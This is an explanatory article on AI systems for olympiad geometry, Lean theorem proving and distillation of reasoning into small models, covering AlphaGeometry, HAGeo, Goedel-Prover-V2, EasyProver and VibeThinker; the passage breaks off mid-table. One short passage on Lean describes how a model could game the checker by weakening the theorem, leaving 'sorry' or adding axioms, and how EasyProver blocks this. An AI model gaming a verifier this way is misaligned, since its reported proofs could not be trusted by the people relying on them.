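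The deduction engine works out everything that follows from the given facts by its rules. One half applies rules of the form "if X, then Y", such as the rule that two triangles with the same three side lengths have the same angles. The other half handles arithmetic with angles, ratios and distances by writing the known equalities as linear equations and solving them together. For example, from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, it derives b = d, because both equal half of a + c. The two halves alternate until neither adds anything new, which takes between a few seconds and a few minutes.

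Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, use the isosceles triangle to show how the language model comes in:

1. The engine starts from AB = AC and runs out of deductions before it reaches the goal.
2. The language model reads the problem and proposes a new point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine runs again. Now BD = DC, AB = AC, and the side AD belongs to both triangle ABD and triangle ACD, so the angles at B and C match. D lies on BC, so these are the angles in the problem.

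A person doesn't need point D, because they can compare the triangle with its own mirror image. Which points are useful depends on the engine's rules, so the model has to learn which ones help this particular engine.

Harder problems need more points (problem 3 of 2015 took three), and most suggestions lead nowhere, so the system tries many. At each stage the model writes 32 suggestions for every diagram under consideration, and the program keeps the 512 most promising diagrams, for up to 16 stages. By a rough count, that allows over 200,000 runs of the engine on a problem the system fails to solve. Although the model is small, it therefore needs a lot of compute at inference. According to the code's instructions, mirrored on Ecosyste.ms, finishing within the contest's time limits takes four graphics cards and 250 parallel processor workers.

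### A hundred million theorems from random diagrams

Few human geometry proofs exist in a form that a program can read, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own proofs. Their program draws a random diagram, and the engine derives all the facts it can. For each of these facts, the program traces the deductions back to the diagram's premises and keeps only what the proof needs.

Suppose a random diagram contains a triangle with AB = AC, the midpoint D of BC and several other points. The engine derives that the angles at B and C are equal, and a trace of the proof shows that it used D but none of the other points. Because the theorem mentions only A, B and C, the program leaves D out of the problem and makes "construct D" the first step of the answer. The model learns which points to add by training on millions of such examples. This resembles backward generation, except that the engine reasons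 forwards.

The program ran on 100,000 processor workers for three days and produced about 500 million proofs, of which 100 million were distinct. About 9 million of these require adding a point to the diagram. The model trained on all 100 million, then again on the 9 million. The training set contained no human proofs and none of the 30 test problems.

### The scores of 2024 and the language model's share

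The test consists of IMO problems from 2000 to 2022 that the formal language can express. Trinh and colleagues compared these methods:

| Method | Solved, of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Gröbner bases, an algebraic method | 4 |
| The engine's geometric rules, without its algebra | 7 |
| Wu's method, also algebraic | 10 |
| The full engine | 14 |
| The full engine, with points from GPT-4 | 15 |
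| The full engine, with points from hand-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The average gold medallist would have solved 25.9 of the same problems and the average silver medallist 22.9, if partial marks count as fractions of a problem.

Adding algebra to the engine doubled its score from 7 to 14 without any learning. Adding the language model raised it to 25, a gain of 11. But the hand-written rules are the better baseline because they also propose points, and the model's gain over them is 7. On a larger set of 231 mostly easier problems, AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% and the hand-written rules solved 92.2%, a difference of 15 problems.

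GPT-4 scored zero when it wrote proofs in ordinary language, often making errors of syntax and logic. When it suggested points for the engine instead, the engine solved one extra problem, for a total of 15. GPT-4 had only instructions and a few examples to go on, while AlphaGeometry's model had trained on 100 million theorems for this task. GPT-4 may also have made too few suggestions, since random points later did far better.

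Trinh and colleagues also tested weakened versions of AlphaGeometry. Without the second round of training, it solved 23 of the 30 problems. It solved 21 after each of four other changes: skipping the first round of training, using a fifth of the data, keeping 8 diagrams instead of 512, and stopping after 2 added points instead of 16. The last two changes cut the possible engine runs from over 200,000 to about 4,000 and about 1,000, respectively. If these versions solved largely the same problems, then a modest search can solve about 21 of the 30, and the full system used nearly all its computation to solve four more.

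### Wu's method on a laptop

The score of 10 for Wu's method turned out to be too low. The Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-tsün published the method in 1978. It replaces a diagram with coordinates and a proof with algebra. For the isosceles triangle, put B at (0, 0), C at (c, 0) and A at (x, y). Then AB = AC means that x² + y² = (x − c)² + y², which simplifies to

c(2x − c) = 0.

The angles at B and C are equal if the two sides rise equally steeply, so that y/x = y/(c − x). This gives the goal

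y(c − 2x) = 0.

Multiplying the left side of the goal by c gives −y times the left side of the given equation. So if the given equation holds and c is not 0 (meaning B and C are different points), the goal holds too. The proof needs no midpoint or insight about the diagram. Wu's method can in principle settle any problem whose facts and goal are equations, but the expressions can grow until the computer runs out of memory, and a person learns little from reading them.

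Three months after AlphaGeometry appeared, *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) reported a new test in which Wu's method solved 15 of the 30 problems. The software could not express four of the others. A laptop solved 14 of the 15 within five seconds each. DeepMind had allowed 48 hours per problem, so the difference from its result probably comes from the software or from how people translated the problems.

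Wu's method and DeepMind's deduction engine, run together without a neural network, solved 21 problems on a laptop, with five minutes for each. AlphaGeometry, which adds a language model to the engine, solved only four more. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry missed, bringing their combined total to 27.

### Random points and simple heuristics

*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents HAGeo, which closed the remaining gap without a neural network. Its deduction engine is about 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's and solved 15 of the 30 problems on its own. When allowed to add random points and try again, up to thousands of times, it solved 25.

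HAGeo raised the score to 28 by choosing points better. It calculates the coordinates of everything in the diagram and looks for points where coincidences occur, such as three lines meeting or the midpoint of a segment lying on an existing circle. It picks a few of these points at random, runs the engine, and tries a different selection if the attempt fails. DeepMind's hand-written rules, which scored 18, were more rigid because they applied only to fixed patterns, such as a pair of midpoints.

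Duan and colleagues also found a mistake in one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs. Its solution to problem 1 of the 2020 Olympiad assumes that three points are collinear without proving it, which reduces the official count of solved problems from 25 to 24. AlphaGeometry's engine both produces and checks the deductions, so an error in its code can go unnoticed.

Thirty problems is a small sample, and many of these are fairly easy by olympiad standards. Duan and colleagues therefore collected 409 more, with difficulty ratings from users of a Chinese mathematics platform. They made 2,048 attempts with random points and 2,048 with HAGeo, each about as many as AlphaGeometry's engine runs.

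| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 161 | 73.3% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| 3–4 | 112 | 39.3% | 55.4% | 77.7% |
| 4–5 | 71 | 18.3% | 18.3% | 40.8% |
| 5–6 | 43 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 11.6% |
| 6–7 | 22 | 0% | 0% | 4.5% |
| All | 409 | 43.3% | 49.9% | 64.3% |

This comparison slightly disadvantages AlphaGeometry. To fit on the test machine, it kept 16 diagrams at each stage instead of 512. It also used its own engine, which is slower than HAGeo's and cannot handle two names for the same point, which some proofs require. A cleaner experiment would pair the language model with HAGeo's engine, but Duan and colleagues don't report one. Even so, a model that had learned to choose points well should beat random choice on the harder problems, and AlphaGeometry only ties with it there.

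AlphaGeometry's 2024 result therefore depended mainly on a good deduction engine and many attempts. The trained model was one workable way to pick the points, but a method that needs less computation has since done better on the same test.

### What the formal language cannot express

All the scores so far leave out problems that the formal language cannot express. Its nine basic relations cover 66% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. It cannot be used to describe one point moving along a circle while another moves along a line, write an equation that adds several angles, or ask for the size of an angle. It also cannot express inequalities, solid geometry or problems with an arbitrary number of points. AlphaGeometry's score falls from 83% to 54% when measured against all 50 problems from those years (a few IMO questions count as two).

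People also had to translate each problem by hand, which can take some mathematical skill. When Duan and colleagues had GPT-4o translate their collection, fewer than 20% of its translations passed the automatic checks without corrections.

### AlphaGeometry 2, where a larger model did not help

DeepMind's successor system extends the language to cover 88% of the problems. The rest involve inequalities, solid geometry, non-linear equations or a variable number of points. Its deduction engine is over 300 times as fast as the old one. Chervonyi and colleagues generated about 300 million theorems from larger random diagrams and trained language models that use Google's Gemini architecture. Several searches run in parallel and share the facts they prove.

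AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50 problems, including all 30 from the original test. An average gold medallist would solve 40.9. The engine alone solved 16, so the other 26 solutions needed points added to the diagram. Finding those 26 depended heavily on search. The system found 2 with the language model's single best guess and 9 with 32 guesses. A full search with one set of settings found 22, and the parallel searches found all 26.

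Model size mattered much less. Chervonyi and colleagues trained models with 51 million, 176 million and 3.3 billion parameters. The larger models had a lower average error per token, as scaling laws predict, but the 3.3-billion-parameter model solved about as many olympiad problems as the smaller ones. Starting from a Gemini model already trained on mathematical text did not change the score either, though such a model suggested somewhat different points, which made it useful alongside the others. With the new engine, one model solved 27 of the 50 problems after only about 200 million tokens of training, the same number as the original system.

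General training can still greatly reduce the amount of geometry data needed. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes InternGeometry, a language-model agent that works with a deduction engine. It trained on 13,000 geometry examples, 0.004% as many as AlphaGeometry 2, and solved 44 of the 50 problems. The 13,000 don't include the language model's earlier training data. A plausible reading of the two results is that broad training makes up for scarce geometry data but adds little when there are 300 million theorems to train on. InternGeometry solved every problem that AlphaGeometry 2 did and two more. The six it missed are the ones that AlphaGeometry 2's language cannot express.

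The general models in Chervonyi and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini Thinking, solved none of the 50 problems. These results were out of date by the time the paper appeared in October 2025.

### General models at the olympiads of 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind's entry at the 2024 IMO still used a geometry engine. It combined AlphaGeometry 2 with AlphaProof, a formal prover, and reached silver-medal standard, according to *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). After experts translated the problems into formal languages, AlphaGeometry 2 solved the one geometry problem within 30 seconds by adding a single point to the diagram.

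A year later, Google entered a general model. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that it scored 35 of 42 points. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind makes AI history with gold medal win* quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying that the model worked from the official problems to finished proofs in natural language, within the contest's 4.5-hour limit. This implies that it used neither a geometry engine nor the engine's formal language. OpenAI's model, also a general one, got the same score. According to Willison (2025), both models solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6.

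Problem 2 that year was the geometry problem, and the specialised systems could solve it too. A new version of AlphaGeometry 2, in which Gemini translates the problem from ordinary language, took 20 seconds. HAGeo took less than 20 seconds on ordinary processors, given the problem in formal language. The specialised programs were probably far cheaper to run than the general models, but they could not attempt the other four problems that the general models solved.

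In July 2026, Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 became the first AI systems to get perfect scores in the IMO's official grading. *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that the organisers released the problems to the companies after the students had finished, and that the rules prohibited human help during the test. Seven of the 666 students also got full marks. Xiaohongshu describes its entry as a large language model, and *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) also treats it as a single model. Neither account mentions a geometry engine. Celia's components are less clear, so it may or may not include one.

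The investor Deedy Das gave the same problems to four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and Moonshot, and reported 42 out of 42 for each. These results did not go through official grading. Moonshot's system, Kimi K3, has about 17,000 times as many parameters as AlphaGeometry's language model.

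## Formal proof in Lean: an 8-billion-parameter prover against a 671-billion-parameter one

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. AlphaGeometry's deduction engine finds and checks proofs only in geometry, whereas Lean covers most of mathematics and leaves finding the proof to the user, which can be a language model. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, reported that a prover with 8 billion parameters beat DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which has 671 billion, on a standard test. General models have since far outperformed both. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 prove 669 of 672 problems on a harder test without extra training, where the best version of Goedel-Prover-V2 had solved 86.

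### What Lean checks

Here is a theorem and its proof:

```
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  exact Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line is the claim that a + b = b + a for any natural numbers a and b. The second line proves it with a fact from Lean's library. If someone changed the plus signs to minus signs, Lean would report an error, because that fact would no longer match the claim. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so Lean rejects a proof with a gap even if the theorem is true.

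A model that can edit the whole file can also pass the check without proving the original theorem. Ganguly and colleagues list three ways to do this: weakening the theorem, leaving in the word `sorry` (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof), and adding a new axiom. Their system blocks all three by preventing changes to the theorem statement, rejecting any `sorry`, and allowing only approved axioms.

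Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what people intended. Problem 6 of the 1983 IMO requires proving an inequality and finding when the two sides are equal. Lin and colleagues found that MiniF2F, the standard test, includes only the inequality, so a model can get full credit without finding the equality cases.

### How a prover makes its own training data

People have written far fewer proofs in Lean than in ordinary language. Developers can make up for this shortage of training data with expert iteration, which *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes as a loop. The model attempts many problems, Lean checks the attempts, and the developers fine-tune the model on the proofs that pass. The improved model then tries the problems that remain unsolved.

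A model that proves a theorem once in 50 attempts on average has a 48% chance of finding at least one proof in 32 attempts, and Lean can verify which attempts succeeded. Training on a successful proof makes similar proofs more likely, which brings somewhat harder theorems within reach. Without a reliable verifier, the developers would have to find the correct proof themselves or train on the incorrect ones too. The method is limited because the model learns nothing from problems it never solves, so it needs a steady supply of problems that it can solve only occasionally.

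Ren and colleagues produced training proofs by breaking hard theorems into steps. DeepSeek-V3, a general model, outlined a proof in Lean and marked each step with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A prover with 7 billion parameters then filled in the steps. When it proved every step, the team had a complete proof of a theorem that the small prover could not prove as a whole. The team trained the 671-billion-parameter prover on a few hundred of these proofs, together with DeepSeek-V3's reasoning, before starting reinforcement learning, in which the prover received a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean accepted and 0 otherwise.

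### The three ingredients of Goedel-Prover-V2

Lin and colleagues added three things to this loop. One was synthetic problems of increasing difficulty. When the prover fails, a Lean command can extract the steps left unproved and turn each into a separate theorem. Some of these are false, so the team also includes their negations. A general model, Qwen3-32B, writes more problems in ordinary language, easier ones if the prover failed and harder ones if it succeeded. For example, it might replace the condition a + b + c = 1 with xy + yz + zx = xyz. For positive numbers the two are equivalent, with a = 1/x, b = 1/y and c = 1/z, but the prover has to find this substitution.

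Another model translates these problems into Lean. Translation had been a serious bottleneck. People who inspected a sample of unsolved problems from an earlier collection found that over 80% were mistranslated. The new translator correctly translated 228 of 300 test problems, compared with 161 for an existing one.

The prover also learns to repair failed proofs. For instance, if a proof cites a library fact that doesn't exist, Lean returns an error message identifying the unknown fact. The prover uses the message and its earlier attempt to write a new version. In the main tests, it could revise a proof up to twice.

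Finally, Lin and colleagues average each newly trained model with the version it started from:

new parameters = (1 − α) × old parameters + α × trained parameters,

where α is between 0 and 1. The reason is that late training makes a model's attempts too similar. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 20% of the time. Its pass@1 is 20%, and with 32 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If more training makes it always solve one problem and never the other, pass@1 rises to 50%, but pass@32 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Averaging restores some of the lost variety.

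### Results with equal numbers of attempts

MiniF2F has 244 test problems, mostly from high-school competitions. PutnamBench takes several hundred harder ones from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. These are the scores without self-correction:

| Prover and parameters | MiniF2F, pass@32 | MiniF2F, pass@8192 | PutnamBench solved, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7 billion | 75.6% | 82.0% | 9 |
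| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671 billion | 82.4% | 88.9% | 22 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8 billion | 84.6% | 90.2% | not reported |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion | 88.1% | 92.2% | 43 |

The 8-billion-parameter prover scored 84.6% on MiniF2F and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover scored 82.4%, a difference of about five problems. With 8,192 attempts, the gap is about three. These results show that the smaller prover matched the larger one on MiniF2F, but not much more. The 32-billion-parameter version has a clearer lead, solving about 14 more problems than the DeepSeek prover on MiniF2F and twice as many on PutnamBench. With self-correction and 184 attempts, it solved 86 PutnamBench problems, while the DeepSeek prover solved 47 with 1,024 attempts.

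The same number of attempts can take different amounts of computation. Like Kimi K3, DeepSeek's prover uses only some of its parameters for each token, about 37 billion of 671 billion. The 32-billion-parameter Goedel prover therefore uses nearly as much computation per token, and the 8-billion-parameter one uses about a fifth as much. The lengths of the attempts may differ too. The large DeepSeek prover wrote an average of about 6,750 tokens per attempt on MiniF2F. Lin and colleagues allowed the Goedel provers up to 30,000 but don't report the average.

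Better data and training made up for a large difference in size, but larger models still did better within each family. DeepSeek's prover gained 6.8 points at pass@32 when it went from 7 to 671 billion parameters, and Goedel-Prover-V2 gained 3.5 points when it went from 8 to 32 billion.

It is harder to tell which of the three ingredients was responsible. Self-correction raised the two models' pass@32 scores on MiniF2F by about two points, to 86.7% and 90.4%, and raised the number of PutnamBench problems the larger model solved from 43 to 57. But corrections use extra tokens, and Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pythagoras-Prover*, treat 32 attempts with corrections as roughly equal in compute to 64 without. On that basis, the gain on MiniF2F is only 0.6 points for each model.

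Longer repair seems more valuable. With up to five revisions and room for 128,000 tokens, Goedel-Prover-V2 reached 92.7% at pass@32, slightly above its score with 8,192 uncorrected attempts. The score dropped substantially when the researchers withheld Lean's error messages, so the gain came partly from that feedback. Lin and colleagues also found that some averages of the old and new parameters gave a better pass@32 than either set alone. They did not separately test the synthetic problems, the most elaborate part of the training method, so it is unknown how much those problems contributed.

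DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a general model fine-tuned for Lean, so both provers were task-specific. Its defeat is evidence that good data can beat size, but doesn't show whether a narrow model can beat a general one. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces a January 2026 leaderboard that allows a rough comparison between narrow and general models. GPT-5 solved 28 PutnamBench problems with one attempt at each and ten tool calls. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 with 184 attempts, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 22 with 32.

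### The larger models behind the small ones

Lin and colleagues built Goedel-Prover-V2 on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, general models from Alibaba. Its first training proofs came from the 7- and 671-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the larger of which it later outperformed. That larger version, running on 144 NVIDIA H100 processors, also supplied examples of repaired proofs. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the first 50,000 examples for the translator.

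A student model can outperform its teacher in Lean because Lean rejects the teacher's failed proofs. The student first trains on the teacher's proofs that passed (distillation), then on its own verified proofs of new problems (expert iteration).

DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter prover has a similar history. Ren and colleagues trained it on the output of the 671-billion-parameter version, which had started from DeepSeek-V3's base model and learned from proof outlines that DeepSeek-V3 wrote.

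Pythagoras-Prover, released in June 2026, was trained in turn on proofs from Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, with some of the problems coming from Qwen models of up to 235 billion parameters. Its 4-billion-parameter version scored 86.1% on MiniF2F at pass@32, beating the large DeepSeek prover, which has about 167 times as many parameters. Leang and colleagues started with about 800,000 proofs that had passed Lean, then expanded the collection to about 2 million without checking the additions. In a sample of 2,000 additions, 87.8% were valid. Training seems to have worked despite some bad examples, so the data need not be perfect as long as it starts from a good set of verified proofs.

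Leang and colleagues also rewrote the MiniF2F problems as simpler, more general or differently worded theorems. Every prover they tested did worse on the rewritten set. Some high scores on the original problems may therefore reflect familiarity with those statements.

### Small open provers in 2026

On PutnamBench, Pythagoras-Prover's 32-billion-parameter version solved 93 problems, only slightly more than Goedel-Prover-V2 a year earlier. The count rose much more in July, when Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) reported that a free model with "6B active parameters" had solved 587 problems, as well as everything in MiniF2F. The model has 119 billion parameters in total, according to Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*. It needs little compute for its ability, but it needs enough memory for all 119 billion parameters and is not small in the same sense as Goedel-Prover-V2.

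Leanstral also works differently from the older provers, which write a whole proof and perhaps correct it a few times. It is an agent that can use tools and revise its work over a long session. The increase from 93 to 587 therefore comes with a change in method as well as size.

| System | Kind of model | PutnamBench solved | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, April 2025 | Lean prover, 671 billion | 47 | 1,024 attempts |
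| Goedel-Prover-V2, August 2025 | Lean prover, 32 billion | 86 | 184 attempts, with corrections |
| Pythagoras-Prover, June 2026 | Lean prover, 32 billion | 93 | up to 64 attempts |
| Leanstral 1.5, July 2026 | Lean agent, 119 billion | 587 | not stated |
| Claude Fable 5 in EasyProver, October 2026 | general | 669 | one run |

(The test grew from 644 to 672 problems over this period, which makes little difference to the ranking.)

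Ganguly and colleagues built the program EasyProver around Claude Fable 5. The model splits a proof into parts and hands them to copies of itself, each with its own workspace. A copy may take dozens of steps to reach one intermediate result and return only that result, so its failed attempts don't fill up the main conversation. The hardest proofs required more than 300 copies. The team did not test Fable 5 without EasyProver, so the 669 is a result for the model and program together.

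Other general models do similarly well. *Numina Fuse* (2026) cites the September 30 leaderboard, on which several systems, including one using DeepSeek V4, had solved all 672 problems. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, run with default settings inside another such program, proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam. Seed-Prover 1.5, which ByteDance trained for Lean, had proved 11.

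Solutions to old Putnam problems are easy to find online, and Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that Fable 5 may have been trained on some of them. It would still have had to turn them into valid Lean. Their results on program verification are harder to explain by memorisation. One test, NTP4VC, has 600 claims about whether programs behave correctly. In figures from early 2026 that Ganguly and colleagues reproduce, general models proved at most 1.7% of the claims with eight attempts, and specialised provers at most 3%. EasyProver settled 99.5%, including nine claims it proved false.

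The team then generated thousands of new claims about short programs, and EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000, given half an hour for each. They have not tried other provers on this set. Because a verifier can check the proofs and the pipeline can produce as many problems as needed, this would be a natural place to test whether a small model trained on the task could again outperform larger ones.

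### Do general models call on small provers?

*Gödel's Poetry* (2025) describes a system that first uses Goedel-Prover-V2 to try to prove a theorem directly. If that fails, the system breaks the theorem into smaller ones and tries again. Hilbert, which uses a general model to plan proofs and a small specialised prover to write them in Lean, had solved 462 PutnamBench problems by January 2026, more than five times as many as Goedel-Prover-V2 did alone.

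This division of labour made sense when general models wrote poor Lean. In EasyProver, Fable 5 both plans the proof and writes the details, with help from Lean's ordinary automated tools. The best results no longer depend on a small prover, though one could still save money on routine steps.

### Machine-checked proofs of open problems

The problems in these tests all have known solutions. In 2026 OpenAI began publishing an unreleased internal model's proofs of open problems. In September, as Scientific American reported, the model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down, with speeds becoming infinite. Lean certified the proof. In October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The model found the proof on October 18,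 and a Lean version followed the next day.

The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture followed on November 24. The conjecture concerns polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. A cube has 3 dimensions and 6 faces, and the shortest path along its edges between opposite corners has 3 steps. In 1957 Warren Hirsch suggested that the number of steps never exceeds the number of faces minus the number of dimensions, which for the cube is 6 − 3 = 3. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only 5%. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in those two numbers always limits the number of steps. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls leading an online collaboration in 2010 that did not settle this question. OpenAI's model constructed polytopes for which the number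 of steps grows faster than any polynomial.

Nobody could check this by building an example. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts, who works on optimization, repeats an AI's estimate that the smallest of these polytopes has 10^(10^19) dimensions. Huiberts had not read the proof but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate. Here, verification both picks out a good attempt and lets specialists rely on a 57-page argument within days.

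A Lean certificate covers only the theorem as it was written in Lean. In December, OpenAI published six papers on four-dimensional spheres that disprove another famous conjecture, the smooth Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that Lean accepted one counterexample, which is enough for the disproof, while the papers also claim that infinitely many exist. Many of OpenAI's other results had no Lean proof in early October, and according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the company warned that some of those "could have issues".

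For an earlier set of ten results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the mathematical arguments to the system but says that staff helped formalize them in Lean.

These results are far beyond the competition problems used to test Goedel-Prover-V2. A competition prover is given a finished statement known to have a fairly short proof, whereas work on an open problem may require new definitions and a long series of intermediate results. Broad mathematical knowledge probably helps with that, but we can't tell from the proofs how large a model has to be. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing time the Hirsch result took or how far its researchers steered the model.

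## Competition mathematics and programming: what small language models borrow from large ones

In competition mathematics and programming, language models usually reason in ordinary language. Unlike Lean, which checks every step of a proof, the marking program checks only the final answer or runs the finished code on test cases. Small models have done surprisingly well under these rules. In November 2025 the Chinese company Sina Weibo released VibeThinker-1.5B, which outscored the original DeepSeek R1 in three mathematics contests with 1.5 billion parameters to R1's 671 billion. But small models of this kind usually begin by imitating reasoning that much larger models wrote out, so comparing parameter counts leaves out much of what went into them.

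### Giving up other abilities for arithmetic

Around 2022, many researchers believed that only models with more than about 100 billion parameters could reason step by step. In *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) proposed that a small model might do well on one kind of task by giving up ability on others, since a large model spreads its capacity over many kinds.

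Fu and colleagues trained FlanT5, a family of small language models, to solve school word problems from a collection called GSM8K. For each of about 7,000 training questions, a large OpenAI model called code-davinci-002 wrote 40 solutions with their working. The researchers kept the roughly 130,000 solutions that reached the right answer and fine-tuned the small models on them. They then measured how far the models' performance had fallen on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 26 other reasoning tests on subjects such as dates and causes.

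| FlanT5 model | GSM8K, before and after | BIG-Bench Hard with working, before and after | BIG-Bench Hard, answer only, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3.0% → 13.4% | 25.9% → 0.1% | 24.2% → 3.1% |
| 760 million | 6.9% → 20.2% | 30.9% → 0.3% | 30.3% → 6.5% |
| 3 billion | 13.5% → 22.4% | 35.8% → 0% | 39.9% → 3.2% |
| 11 billion | 16.1% → 27.1% | 41.8% → 0% | 47.4% → 19.6% |

The largest fine-tuned model averaged 40.8% across four sets of word problems, compared with 35.9% for Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA and 78.9% for the teacher. Size still helped, since each fine-tuned model beat the smaller ones on GSM8K.

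The models' scores on other tasks fell to zero or close to it, but this probably overstates how much ability they lost. Several of the BIG-Bench Hard tests offer a few fixed choices, so guessing would score well above zero, and the models had probably stopped giving answers in the expected form. The scores collapsed early in training, within the first 10,000 to 20,000 examples. More recent small models seem to lose less, perhaps because their developers mix in other kinds of training data.

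### How one model learns from another's working

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a general model that reasons at length before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes smaller models made by distillation, in which DeepSeek fine-tuned open Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 training samples that R1 generated.

Suppose the problem is to find the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 100. The answer is 1, and a student model that sees only the answer can do little except memorise it. R1's written reasoning, called a trace, might try a few powers, notice that 7^4 = 2,401 leaves a remainder of 1, and conclude that 7^100, which is (7^4)^25, does too. During fine-tuning, the student learns to predict each token of this trace from the ones before it. This gives it practice in looking for a power that leaves 1, a method that also works on other problems, and in habits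 such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. On contest problems from 2024, R1 wrote almost 8,800 tokens of reasoning on average, so a single problem gives the student thousands of tokens to learn from.

The table gives results on three tests. AIME is an American mathematics contest for strong school students. Its two papers a year have 30 problems in total, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999. LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions.

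| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 32.9% | 49.9% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 16.9% | 33.8% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 37.6% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 53.1% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 57.2% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, 671 billion | 79.8% | 65.9% | 71.5% |

The smallest student scored higher than GPT-4o on AIME but lower on the other two tests. GPT-4o was not trained to reason at length (it wrote about 700 tokens per contest problem), which probably explains much of its poor AIME score. Among the Qwen students, all distilled from R1, larger models scored higher on every test.

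### Copying a stronger model compared with practising alone

A small model can also learn by reinforcement learning, without a teacher's traces. DeepSeek compared the two methods on copies of the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The copy trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, while the copy fine-tuned on R1's traces scored 72.6% and 57.2%.

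Imitation can work with very little data. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 920 examples from R1 scored 61.2% on AIME 2024. The best of three same-sized models that used only reinforcement learning scored 50.6% after training on 17,000 problems.

The likely reason is that a model learning from its own attempts, like the Lean provers, learns nothing from problems it never solves. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing a success to learn from, whereas a teacher's trace supplies one immediately. However, the comparison leaves out the cost of first training the teacher, R1.

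### VibeThinker-1.5B

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, combined the two methods. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which Alibaba had trained mostly on mathematics, on worked solutions. Along the way they saved copies of the model and tested them separately on algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics. They wanted varied attempts, as in the Goedel-Prover-V2 work, so for each subject they chose the copy with the best pass@k rather than the best pass@1. They then averaged the parameters of the four chosen copies.

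Reinforcement learning followed, first on mathematics and then on code. It gave most weight to problems that the model solved about half the time:

weight = exp(−λD), where D = p ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.5).

p is the share of attempts that succeed, and λ sets how quickly the weight falls. With λ = 1, a problem solved half the time has weight 1, and one solved nine times in ten has weight 0.69. The varied solutions from the first stage help because a model that tries several approaches is more likely to succeed on some of its attempts when others fail.

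The two stages took about 3,900 hours on NVIDIA H800 processors, which Xu and colleagues price at $7,800. They put the equivalent cost for R1 at $294,000. The $7,800 excludes the cost of Alibaba's training of the base model and of running whichever models generated the solutions in the training data, although it is often quoted as the cost of the model.

| Test | Base model | VibeThinker-1.5B | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 |
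|---|---|---|---|
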